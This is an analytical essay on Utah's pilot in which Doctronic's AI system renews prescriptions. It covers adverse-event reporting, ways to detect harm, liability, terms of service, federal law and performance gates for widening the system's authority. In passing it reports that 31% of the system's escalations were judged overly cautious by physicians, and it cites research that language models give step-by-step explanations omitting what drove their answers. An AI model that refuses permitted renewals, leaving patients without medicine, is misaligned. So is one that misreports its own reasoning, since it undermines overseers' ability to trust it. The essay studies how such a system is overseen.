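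The outcome must also be one "resulting from a renewal". If Doctronic hears that he went to the hospital, it still has to decide whether the spironolactone was the cause, and it has an interest in the answer. Under a broader rule, American makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a death or serious injury once information reasonably suggests that their device may have caused or contributed to it. That rule also depends on what the company knows, but it sets a deadline and doesn't require proof. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's program, so the device rule seems unlikely to help here.

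Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for reporting a serious outcome. In Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as acne, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

Patients can report problems to the state directly, and Doctronic must show them how before the interview begins. The Office takes general concerns itself but directs complaints about a clinician's conduct to the licensing division and complaints about deceptive business practices to a third agency. This split is reasonable for the agencies, but a patient who knows only that he got ill after a renewal might not know which one to choose, so it would help if the agencies pooled what they received.

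The state's general procedure for AI health pilots, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, goes somewhat further than Doctronic's contract. It calls for monthly data on adverse events and an open channel for reporting them between monthly reports. Companies should also publish a quarterly report or announcement, but its minimum contents cover the pilot's phase and disagreements with reviewers, not adverse events. New applicants must outline how they would monitor for adverse events, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*.

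### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That wording is careful and accurate. Doctronic has publicly made a much stronger claim, that there have been no adverse events, which the reporting system can't support.

Doctors and patients report few drug reactions, even where national systems exist to collect the reports. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that these systems missed a median of 94% of adverse reactions. For serious reactions, the median was lower, at 80%, in some of the general practice studies. Utah's pilot may miss fewer because it is small and many critics are watching it, but it may miss more because a report of a reaction to spironolactone is useful to Utah only if somebody also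 knows that an AI system renewed the prescription.

If five patients were seriously harmed and each case had a 6% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.94⁵, or 73%. Even if each case had a 20% chance, there would be no reports about a third of the time.

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the number of harmed patients. With no reports, that limit is 50 (3 ÷ 0.06) if 6% of harms are reported and 15 if 20% are. Either number would be terrible out of fewer than 600 completed renewals. The true number is very probably far lower because physicians have had to approve every renewal in advance, but that requirement ends with the second phase.

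### Looking for harm

The alternative is to search for errors. The methods below vary widely in how well they suit a small program. The speeds assume 67 renewals a month, roughly the most the pilot averaged from January through September.

| Method | What it needs | Speed at the pilot's volume | Would it find this man's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Staff to contact patients and chase those who don't answer | About two weeks after each renewal | Probably not, because he feels well |
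| Follow-up blood test | A physician's order and a laboratory visit | Two to three weeks | Yes |
| Search of clinic records | The patient's consent and a working connection | The same day | Yes, as a missing test |
| Repeat search of the dispensing record | Permission to query Surescripts again | Weeks or months | Only after another doctor reacts |
| Linkage to claims and hospital data | Identifiers, a legal basis and a comparison group | Nearly three years to detect a doubling of harm | Only after he reaches a hospital |
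| Control chart | A regular count of errors | Roughly six to eight months to detect a doubling of errors | No, if the system has always made it |

The first four methods check one patient at a time, so they work as well with 67 renewals a month as with 10,000. The last two look for a change or difference in a rate, which requires more renewals than the pilot has.

Calling every patient two weeks after a renewal would take about 11 hours a month at ten minutes a call. The calls could find symptoms that patients don't report on their own. In a study published in 2003, Gandhi and colleagues surveyed 661 primary care patients in Boston and found that a quarter had had an adverse drug event. Better care could have shortened or eased 51 of the events, and in 19 of those the patient hadn't told the doctor about the symptoms.

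Doctronic already gets a kind of follow-up when patients return for their next renewal, and Fierce Healthcare reported heavy repeat use. But patients who are in the hospital, or whose doctor has stopped the drug, won't return, so those who do are likely to look healthier than the whole group. Follow-up should therefore focus on patients who don't come back or don't answer the phone.

For drugs that affect potassium or the kidneys, the follow-up should include a blood test, because a phone call alone would miss the man in the example.

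A computer can search clinic records for dangerous combinations before anyone feels ill. In the PINCER trial, which Avery and colleagues published in 2012, English general practices searched for several such hazards. One was a patient aged 75 or over on long-term treatment with a diuretic such as furosemide or an ACE inhibitor such as lisinopril, without a test of kidney function and blood salts in the previous 15 months. Six months later, the odds of this error were about half as high in practices where a pharmacist helped correct the problems as in practices that received only the search results.

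Utah could run the same kind of search on any Doctronic patient who agrees to share records. For other patients, the company could recheck the dispensing record after a month or two. A reduced dose, a replacement drug or a new prescription for a potassium-lowering medicine would suggest that a doctor had found a problem. This check would find only errors that somebody had already noticed, but Doctronic might otherwise never hear of them.

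Insurance claims show visits and which tests a clinic billed for, but not the results. Hospital data show diagnoses. Linking both to a list of renewals would find errors that patients never complained about and doctors never reported.

Spironolactone is a good example. A 1999 trial made the drug popular for heart failure. Juurlink and colleagues later linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million older people in Ontario. Among heart failure patients taking drugs like lisinopril, admissions for high potassium had risen from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001. Individual hospitals had been treating these patients all along, but the study didn't come out until 2004, almost five years after the trial.

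Utah's pilot is far too small to repeat that. Suppose 1% of comparable patients go to an emergency department with a medicine-related problem within 90 days, and the AI system doubles this to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

At 67 renewals a month, with a different patient each time, that takes nearly three years, which is longer than the signed agreement can last, even with its one extension. At 10,000 a month, it takes about a week, plus the 90 days and however many months the claims take to arrive.

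The state would also need to prepare early to link patients' prescription records to their hospital visits. It can't do this with the monthly reports, which don't include identifiable patient records. The agreement requires Doctronic to explain how it will use and share data before a patient starts, and that explanation would have to cover linkage. Hospitals may now be easier to bring in, since Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's AI experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), though this doesn't mean that they will share emergency data on Doctronic's patients.

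Prescription records may not show which renewals an AI system issued, because every AI renewal goes out under the name of a physician who might also write ordinary prescriptions after video visits. The law firm Quarles, in its newsletter *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, asks how the records will show that an AI system issued a renewal and whether pharmacies will be able to identify these renewals for an audit. A notice that the pharmacist reads once is enough when the medicine is dispensed, but linking the renewal to later records requires a code that stays in the prescription record. The agreement doesn't specify such a code.

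A control chart plots a count each month and signals when the count is higher than chance would easily explain. Physicians have found about 13 serious disagreements in 600 renewals, or roughly 2%. At 67 renewals a month, the expected count is 1.3. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above that, so the chart would signal at five or more disagreements. False alarms would occur about once every seven or eight years. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, the chart would take between seven and eight months on average to signal.

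A cumulative chart does better by remembering earlier months. Each month it adds the new count and subtracts an allowance of two, never going below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + errors this month − 2)

If the chart signals when its total reaches four, false alarms are about as rare as before, and a doubled error rate takes a little under six months to detect. At 10,000 renewals a month, either chart would detect the doubling in the first month.

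These charts can only show errors that someone has already found. In the third phase, clinicians would sample three to seven cases a month, so there would be almost nothing to plot. A chart of reported harm would show zero most of the time whether or not patients were safe.

A chart also won't reveal errors that have been there from the beginning. If the system has always renewed spironolactone without a kidney test result, those errors are part of the baseline. Doctronic should still keep a chart because charts are good for catching a bad software update. The chart should have separate lines for high-risk medicines so that a change in the mix of drugs doesn't cause false alarms.

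### Compared with whom?

Finding harm doesn't show that the AI system caused more of it than ordinary renewal would have. The man's own clinic might also have renewed his spironolactone without a test. A fair comparison needs similar patients. Comparing the system's users with patients who renewed through a clinic would test whether it is as safe as the usual route, while comparing them with patients who ran out of medicine would test whether it is better than no renewal. The system's users could easily do worse than the first group and better than the second, and which comparison matters depends on what they would otherwise have done.

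People who choose Doctronic differ from those who don't, in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Some come because they have no regular doctor. Others may come because their doctor refused to renew without a blood test, which would bring in the patients who most need the test. But people who make the effort to renew online may look after themselves well. In 2006, Simpson and colleagues pooled studies of how reliably patients took their medicine and how many died. Among patients given a placebo, the odds of dying were a little over half as high for those who took it reliably as for those who didn't. Since the placebo had no effect, the difference must have come from the patients themselves.

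An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1% of patients with a regular doctor and 3% of those without one visit an emergency department within 90 days, whether they renew through Doctronic or a clinic. If 60% of Doctronic's users have no regular doctor, their overall rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%. If 10% of clinic patients have none, the clinic rate is 1.2%. The AI system would look almost twice as dangerous as the clinics, even though how patients renewed had no effect on their emergency visits.

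In this example, an analyst can solve the problem by comparing patients who have a doctor only with others who have one, and doing the same for patients without. Adjusting for something nobody recorded, such as falling kidney function, is much harder. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in May that the pilot's monitoring program was designed to address the lack of evidence on safety and effectiveness. But the agreement's monthly figures cover only Doctronic's own users, and the annual report that the state's general procedure calls for would include measures such as fewer emergency visits without naming a comparison group.

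Random assignment would solve most of this problem. Everyone who asks for an eligible renewal could have an equal chance of getting a decision from the AI system or from a physician who has access to records and responds promptly and free of charge. The analysis should count patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they gave up halfway. Otherwise, escalation would remove the most difficult cases from the AI group, and the system would look safer than it is. A trial would need thousands of patients to compare hospital visits, but it could compare a more common outcome much sooner, such as how many patients have an up-to-date kidney test after 90 days.

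The state also has an easier option because the rules require each medication group to advance separately. If the cardiovascular medicines enter the second phase while the others remain in the first, the state could compare how results change in the two sets. The comparison would be rough because the drugs differ, and at the present volume it would detect only very large effects.

### Patients who should have got their medicine

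A renewal that doesn't go through can also harm a patient. Suppose a recently married woman's bottle carries her old surname, so the software sends her to technical support. She takes metoprolol, a heart medicine on Doctronic's list, because she has had a heart attack. It is Friday afternoon, and she has two tablets left. Stopping metoprolol suddenly can cause chest pain or another heart attack in someone with coronary disease.

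If that happens, the hospital will record a heart attack in a woman who has already had one. The company's duty to report adverse outcomes covers only those that result from a renewal. She didn't get one, so the company doesn't have to report her heart attack unless she complains. The agreement also requires a monthly count of denials, but the count doesn't distinguish a denial that sent her to her own doctor the same day from one that left her without tablets for three weeks.

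More than 1,700 requests from January through September didn't end in a renewal by the AI. Checking the dispensing record 30 days after each of these requests would show whether a pharmacy had supplied the medicine, and after how long a gap. Software could run these checks, about 190 a month. The checks wouldn't work reliably for patients whose identity the system never confirmed, so someone would have to contact those patients.

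A gap in a patient's medicine after a refusal doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, because a doctor may have stopped the drug. Comparing refused patients with approved ones doesn't prove it either, because the system is supposed to refuse the sicker ones. Escalations that doctors considered overly cautious, which TechTarget reported were 31% of the total, avoid both problems. A physician had already judged that these patients could have had the renewal, so any days without medicine after the request resulted from the delay. At the rates from the first five months, there were at most about 70 such cases by the end of September, few enough for one person to check in a week.

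## Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose the hospital does trace the man's dangerous potassium level to a spironolactone renewal from Doctronic. His family will want to know what caused the mistake, who has to pay for the harm, and whether anyone can lose a license over it. For an ordinary renewal, all three answers usually start with the doctor who signed it. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues describe a short line of responsibility in that case, made up of a named clinician, a license, a board and a malpractice insurer. They argue that an AI renewal splits it among five parties: the company that built the system, a contract physician who checked earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient, who accepted the company's terms.

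### Finding the cause

A patient's prescription is renewed even though his kidneys have become too weak for the drug since his last kidney test, 18 months ago. At least six different failures could have led to this renewal.

| Failure | How it could have happened here | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The system never received a kidney result | A list of the data the system requested and received |
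| Wrong answer from the patient | He said the test was last month | The interview word for word, beside the laboratory's dates |
| Model error | He said it was 18 months ago, and the model noted his tests as up to date | His words beside the model's summary of them |
| Badly set rule | The rule accepted any test the patient remembered | The rules in force that day, with a history of changes |
| Reviewer's miss | The page showed the old date, and the physician accepted the renewal | What the physician saw, for how long, and what they entered |
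| Pharmacy error | The pharmacy supplied tablets of twice the strength | The prescription as sent, beside the pharmacy's own record |

Several of these can be true at once. If he truthfully said he remembered a test, and the system approved the renewal on that basis, both the missing result and the permissive rule contributed to the wrong renewal.

Investigators could separate the causes by rerunning the case with the missing kidney result of 28 added and nothing else changed. If the system then escalates, the missing result made the difference. If it still approves, the rule or the model would have failed even with full information. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, they would need to repeat each run, perhaps 100 times, and count the approvals. They would also need the exact software version that handled his request, which Doctronic may no longer be able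 to run if it depends on another company's model.

The proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* promises to log every decision point, "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log can record which data arrived and which rule applied, but the model's reasoning is harder to recover. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give plausible step-by-step explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. Rerunning the case is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its decision than the model's explanation.

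The log is also less useful if the patient can't get it. The proposal describes it as "available for review" but doesn't specify who may review it or how long Doctronic must keep it. The agreement exempts the AI system from the usual telehealth duty to keep and share patient records. The state may have meant only that Doctronic needn't build a full chart for someone who wants one renewal, but the company could end up with a detailed account of the decision that the patient has no right to see under Utah's telehealth law.

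Federal privacy law, which the agreement leaves in force, may help him because it generally gives patients access to records that a health care provider uses to make decisions about them. Those records should include the interview, though it is less clear whether they include the model's intermediate steps. Utah generally gives patients two years from discovering a malpractice injury to sue, and no more than four from the event. Doctronic should therefore keep its logs for at least four years, even though the agreement can run for only two.

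### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah's medical licensing law makes unlawful conduct, including practicing without a license, a third-degree felony, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Division of Professional Licensing can also impose administrative penalties. Schedule A of the agreement suspends the Division's enforcement against two parties.

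Doctronic is one of the parties that answer for a wrong renewal. The Division won't pursue it for unlicensed practice when the AI system renews prescriptions as the proposal describes, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Renewing a medicine outside the formulary would break the agreement, but a renewal that followed every rule wouldn't, even if it harmed someone. The company has no medical license to suspend, so the state's main sanction is to end the agreement.

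The other is the physician whose name goes on the prescription. The Division won't discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who doesn't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. The waiver extends to unprofessional conduct, including a rule against prescribing without enough information to identify reasons not to use the drug. That is the main complaint about a system that can't see blood results. (The agreement cites the conduct rules for physicians as part of title 59, which is Utah's tax code. The link leads to the right section, in title 58.)

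The waiver probably doesn't protect phase-one reviewers, because they read and approve renewals rather than only lending their names. It would protect most named prescribers in phase three, but not for a renewal where the prescriber notices something wrong and phones the patient. The Division probably wouldn't punish the physician for calling, but it could then examine how the physician handled the case, while a colleague who never looked would stay protected. The state should make clear that contacting a patient or pharmacist never removes the protection.

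Pharmacists at outside pharmacies get no waiver. The agreement also does not limit the remedies of any state body other than the Division, so as written, a prosecutor could still bring a criminal case. A prosecution seems very unlikely, because the agreement expressly allows the company to renew prescriptions.

The State of Utah lists liability, professional conduct and unlicensed practice among the policy areas that stakeholders have asked it to examine. One of its long-term ideas is to license AI systems much as it licenses physicians, with continuing enforcement by the Division. The regulator could then at least suspend a system's license.

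### What patients signed away

The agreement preserves the right of anyone harmed by the AI system to seek a legal remedy from Doctronic. The company must also cover claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work. But Doctronic's terms of service removed much of the legal recourse that the agreement had preserved for patients. Michelle Mello raised this problem early, in commentary summarized in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

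The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed those terms in its May memorandum and demanded changes. It reasoned that Doctronic was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. By late June Doctronic had made most of the changes in its revised *Terms of Service*, and they were still there in November.

| | Terms before the change | State's demand in May | Terms in late November |
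|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable" | Remove the clause and don't replace it | Clause gone; each renewal is the practice of medicine by the named physician |
| Doctor–patient relationship | None | Delete the denial for renewals | Exists with the named physician |
| Damages | At most $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Lift the cap for renewals | At most the limits of the applicable insurance |
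| Disputes | Individual arbitration | No demand | Individual arbitration, unless the patient opts out within 30 days |

At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the old cap above $200. American courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of malpractice claims, so they might not have enforced the old terms, but the terms could still have discouraged patients from suing.

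Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in August that the terms denied that a doctor–patient relationship existed. Nonalgorithmic repeated this in November, when it was already out of date for Utah renewals. Their concern about arbitration still applies.

Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service* in effect in late November, a patient who doesn't opt out gives up the right to a jury trial and can't join a class action. Small claims can still go to court. The terms also exclude punitive damages and indirect losses where the law allows. A patient who knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information may have to cover the company's costs from a resulting claim. This could apply to the apixaban patient if she hid her bruises to avoid a delay.

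Arbitration also keeps the legal questions open. Mello told Marketplace, in an interview excerpted by Stanford Law School, that it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts haven't settled this, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". If injured patients have to take their claims to a private arbitrator, the question may still not reach a court.

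A smaller change in the terms concerns the physician. The June version described renewals as issued "under the supervision and on the authority of" a licensed physician. The November version drops "supervision" and calls the physician a "named prescriber", the phrase Schedule A uses for someone exempt from discipline. In both versions, the renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine even if they never read it.

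### The insurance behind the promise

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls this coverage "contractual" and suggests that it may influence how regulators and courts assign responsibility. But the signed agreement requires only that the company have the financial resources to use the technology responsibly, not that it carry malpractice insurance.

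This gap matters more now that the terms tie the most a patient can recover to the policy's limits, which the terms don't disclose. If Doctronic bought a smaller policy, patients could recover less.

The terms also limit the company's "aggregate liability", which could mean that all injured patients share one limit. Suppose the policy pays up to $3 million a year and a faulty software update injures 20 patients, each owed $250,000. The claims would total $5 million, so each patient might get 60% of what they were owed. Utah could require a minimum amount of coverage that continues after the pilot ends, since some patients will discover their injuries late.

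### Suing over a doctor's judgment, a product or a pharmacy

To win a malpractice claim, the man with the failing kidneys would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, that their care fell below the professional standard, and that this caused his injury. The new terms make the duty much easier to prove, because they acknowledge a relationship with the named physician.

A breach of the standard of care is harder to prove. An expert could testify that a careful doctor wouldn't renew spironolactone alongside lisinopril without a kidney test in the past 18 months. Doctronic could cite the state's May memorandum, which describes covering clinicians who approve renewals with little review of recent tests. If many doctors would have done the same, the system may not have fallen below the customary standard. He would also need to show that a test would have prevented the injury, and the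 log and the repeated runs would help him do that. Even if he won, Utah's malpractice law has long capped damages for pain and suffering at $450,000, except when the patient dies.

A product liability claim would target the system's design rather than anyone's medical judgment. This kind of claim suits a software error well because the same defect affects every similar patient. The plaintiff would argue that a system able to renew spironolactone without a kidney result is unreasonably dangerous and that a safer design was available. The state has already described such a design by proposing that Doctronic have laboratory results on file before it renews apixaban or chlorthalidone.

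It is uncertain whether a court would treat the system as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. Doctronic could reply that a renewal is a medical service, as its terms now state.

The pharmacy may also have to answer for a wrong renewal. Quarles asks how a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility" applies when an AI system makes the decision. That phrase comes from a federal rule on controlled substances, which the pilot excludes, but pharmacists still have a general duty to take reasonable care. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), Utah's supreme court declined to require pharmacists to warn patients about a drug's general risks, partly because a physician stands between the patient and the drug. In *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), it allowed a negligence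 claim against a pharmacy that had filled prescriptions for a diet drug after its withdrawal from the market.

The reasoning in the 2003 case is weaker if no physician has read the renewal. A patient's lawyer could also argue that the "AI-generated" label gave the pharmacist a reason to look more closely. Yet the pharmacist usually can't see kidney results either, so the label may give more responsibility to someone who has no better information than the system.

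If several defendants share the fault, the patient could recover less than the full amount, even if everyone agreed that he deserved all of it, because Utah generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share. Suppose his losses are $300,000, and the fault is 50% Doctronic's, 20% the physician's, 20% the pharmacy's and 10% his own. He can recover $270,000, but only by pursuing all three. His claim against Doctronic would probably go to arbitration, while his claim against the pharmacy could go to court. The arbitrator might put most of the blame on the pharmacy and the jury might put most of it on Doctronic, so he would recover too little from each.

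### Federal law

State permission doesn't settle the federal questions, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal approvals it needs. According to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen examined in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2026 whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should review the system as a medical device before its use, and whether AI renewals could violate federal misbranding law.

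On the device question, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said.

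The FDA's hands-off approach does not amount to approval, and a later administration could change it. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device rules if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That exemption fits phase three poorly because no clinician will see most renewals before the patient takes the medicine.

FDA approval wouldn't necessarily help an injured patient, though. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the agency's most rigorous form of device approval blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer. Without that approval, the man can pursue more of his possible claims.

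If a pharmacy dispenses a prescription drug without a prescription from a licensed practitioner, the drug counts as misbranded, so the pharmacy would be the first to break the law. Doctronic's arrangement formally meets this requirement by putting a licensed physician's name on every renewal.

But that answer is hard to reconcile with Schedule A. The physician has to be the prescriber for federal purposes, yet the state won't discipline them under the rules for prescribers because they have done so little. A court might accept both positions, but a stronger claim that the physician made the decision weakens the reason for exempting them from discipline.

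The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would remove the need for a named physician by letting AI systems qualify as prescribers. Quarles notes that state law would also have to authorize the system to prescribe the drug. Utah may not meet that condition now, because its permission comes from a temporary contract that waives enforcement. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

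### The nearest human

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

When an automated system kills someone, the person supervising it may be convicted even if the company is not charged. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

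Doctronic's reviewers are in a similar position. They check a system that is usually right, they may have no laboratory results, and the company decides what appears on the page and how many cases they get. They can ask for more information or refuse, but the research on automation bias gives good reason to expect that even conscientious reviewers will miss some errors.

Many economists and lawyers would instead put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Here that is usually Doctronic, because it can protect every patient on spironolactone by adding a kidney test requirement once, while a reviewer can protect only the patients whose cases they read.

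The argument is sound, but it depends on injured patients making claims. Suppose the system renews spironolactone 2,400 times a year, seriously harming 12 patients, and each injury is valued at $250,000. Requiring a kidney test would cost the company $100 per renewal, or $240,000 a year, and prevent ten of the injuries. The requirement is clearly worthwhile because it avoids $2.5 million of harm.

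However, few injured patients sue. Studdert and colleagues reported in 2000 that 97% of the negligently injured hospital patients in their study of Utah and Colorado did not sue. If only 3% of Doctronic's injured patients claimed and won, the test requirement would save the company $75,000 in damages. The company would then lose money by requiring the test, unless bad publicity or the state's reaction to the injuries would have cost it enough to make up the difference. Company liability therefore works best when someone looks for errors and tells the patients. The agreement should include an explicit duty to tell a patient when a later review finds that a renewal was wrong, but it has none.

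Making only the company liable could also make reviewers careless. A physician who ignores a potassium result shown on the page should answer for that. It is much less fair to hold them responsible for missing a result that never appeared, or for errors made when their workload left them one minute per case. The log used to identify the cause of an error could also help divide responsibility this way, if it records what the reviewer saw and how much time they had.

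### One renewal under two kinds of review

Suppose the request from the man on spironolactone arrives while physicians still approve every renewal. The page shows that he remembers a blood test but includes no date or result, and the physician approves the renewal after a minute. The missing result and the permissive rule both contributed to the wrong renewal, but so did the physician, who could have asked when the test was.

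The physician is now the easiest person to blame. The patient can sue the physician for malpractice, and Schedule A probably doesn't shield the physician from discipline, because they reviewed the case. If an insurer pays a claim for the physician, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before granting a doctor privileges. If the settlement names only the company, no report is filed on the physician. Doctronic designed the page and the rule, but it has no license at risk. Elish worried about a similar situation.

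Suppose the same request arrives in phase three, when clinicians check 5–10% of renewals after issuance, and his isn't checked. No reviewer missed anything, but under the terms of service the named physician has still practiced medicine on a patient they may never have heard of. A malpractice claim would have to focus on what that physician did beforehand, such as adopting a protocol that accepts any blood test the patient remembers having. The terms describe renewals as authorized "under that physician's protocol", but if the company wrote the protocol and the physician only signed it, the physician had little control over the decision.

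Schedule A would protect that physician from discipline. Doctronic would also keep its waiver if it had followed the agreement, and a pharmacist who took reasonable care would have done nothing wrong. The man could still seek compensation from the company, up to its insurance limits, but probably nobody would have to explain the decision to a licensing board.

If the patient's case did land in the monthly sample and the reviewer missed the problem, the reviewer failed to stop the renewal but didn't cause it. They could fairly answer only for harm that a prompt phone call would have prevented, so the date of the review would matter as much as its result.

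Utah could fill the disciplinary gap before phase three by requiring a licensed medical director to approve the rules for each group of medicines and answer for them. Pharmacies already have a similar role, the pharmacist-in-charge, who is responsible for how the pharmacy operates. The director would need the power to change a rule or stop renewals of a drug. Otherwise the director would be another crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could not prevent. A director with that power could fairly be asked why the system accepted a patient's memory of a blood test when nobody had seen the result.

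## When to widen, pause or withdraw the system's authority

A medical director could stop the system from renewing one drug. The state makes the larger decisions, such as whether the system may issue renewals before a physician approves them and when it should lose that power. The state's contract with Doctronic sets how many cases physicians must review before each step, but not what results the reviews must produce.

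### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no targets for them. The phase one benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's computer. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

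A rise in the first benchmark isn't clearly good or bad. If the system began approving 90% of requests instead of 72%, it might have become more accurate or less careful. None of the listed measures counts harmful renewals.

Even after 250 filled prescriptions, a medication group needs approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to leave phase one. The Office can therefore hold back a group with a poor record. In its general answers about clinical pilots, the Office wrote that a tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. But Doctronic's signed agreement contains no such number, so outsiders can't tell what record would count as poor.

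State law doesn't supply one either. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, deleted the Office's duty to work with companies on benchmarks and to assess outcomes. The amended law does require the Office to audit each company regularly while its agreement lasts.

Officials can more easily keep a company in phase one if everyone agreed beforehand on what would keep it there. Neither Doctronic nor Utah has much to gain from a long first phase, since Doctronic wants to show that its system can work alone and Utah announced the pilot as a national first. One argument for still leaving officials some discretion is that three wrong renewals of one drug for the same reason may be easier to fix than three unrelated ones, yet both count the same under a fixed limit.

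### A gate with numbers

Suppose Utah wrote a performance gate for blood pressure drugs that can affect the kidneys or potassium. Independent physicians would classify a false approval as serious if it could have put the patient in the hospital. The gate might have three parts:

1. **Maximum rate.** The reviews must rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of serious false approvals above 0.5%.
2. **Minimum number of cases.** By the rule of three, this takes 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 approvals with no serious error. All 600 must come from this group, so statin renewals don't count.
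3. **Early stop.** If reviewers find four serious false approvals within the first 200, the system stops deciding these renewals until Doctronic has found and fixed the cause.

A single serious error in 600 approvals would keep the group in phase one. Utah could allow a second chance, in which reviewers continue to 950 approvals and the group passes if they find no further serious error. The table gives the chance of each result.

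| True rate of serious false approvals | Passes at 600 | Passes if a second chance is allowed | Stopped within the first 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 78% | Almost never |
| 1 in 200 (the limit) | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 in 100 | Almost never | Almost never | 85% |

Without the second chance, a system five times better than the limit would fail the review almost half the time. The second chance helps that system a lot, but raises the odds of passing for a system right at the limit only from 5% to 8%. Those odds would keep rising if Utah kept granting chances, so it has to fix the number before the first review.

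These figures assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they caught only 80% of the errors in planted cases, the minimum would rise from 600 to 750 cases. An anticoagulant gate would need a lower limit and far more cases. At the pilot's present volume, most groups would stay in phase one for years. That would be inconvenient for Doctronic, but it reflects how little anyone knows about the system's rare errors.

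Phase two needs a further rule because patients may take the medicine before a physician has reviewed the renewal. One confirmed serious injury should be enough to restore prior physician approval for that group during an investigation. Waiting for a statistically convincing number of injuries would be hard to defend when prior approval would take a few extra hours of physicians' time.

### How drug trials stop early

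People who run a drug trial usually hope the drug works, which makes them poor judges of when to stop. Many large trials therefore have a monitoring board of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. At set intervals, while the researchers still don't know which patients got the drug, the board compares the results so far with limits written before the trial began. The sponsor usually decides whether to stop the trial, but would find it very hard to justify ignoring the board's recommendation to do so.

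One of the best-known cases involved flecainide, the heart rhythm drug that Utah has since taken off Doctronic's formulary. In the 1980s doctors gave flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving both drugs on their monitoring board's advice. By then 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

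The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as doctors expected, so they would have seemed successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats. Agreement with physicians is also an indirect measure. It may well be a sign of safe renewals, but Utah needs data on patient outcomes to find out.

A monitoring board for the pilot would need that data, a comparison group, and limits agreed in advance. Utah listed a clinical trial framework among its long-term options for regulating medical AI, so officials have at least considered something similar. A board of three or four people could start with the existing monthly reports if it had the authority to recommend a pause and the Office had to answer in public.

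### When the software changes

The agreement allows regular updates to Doctronic's system but doesn't require the company to repeat any tests afterward. This could defeat much of the purpose of the phases. If physicians approve 250 renewals by one version and Doctronic then replaces the model, the new version can start issuing renewals without having passed that review.

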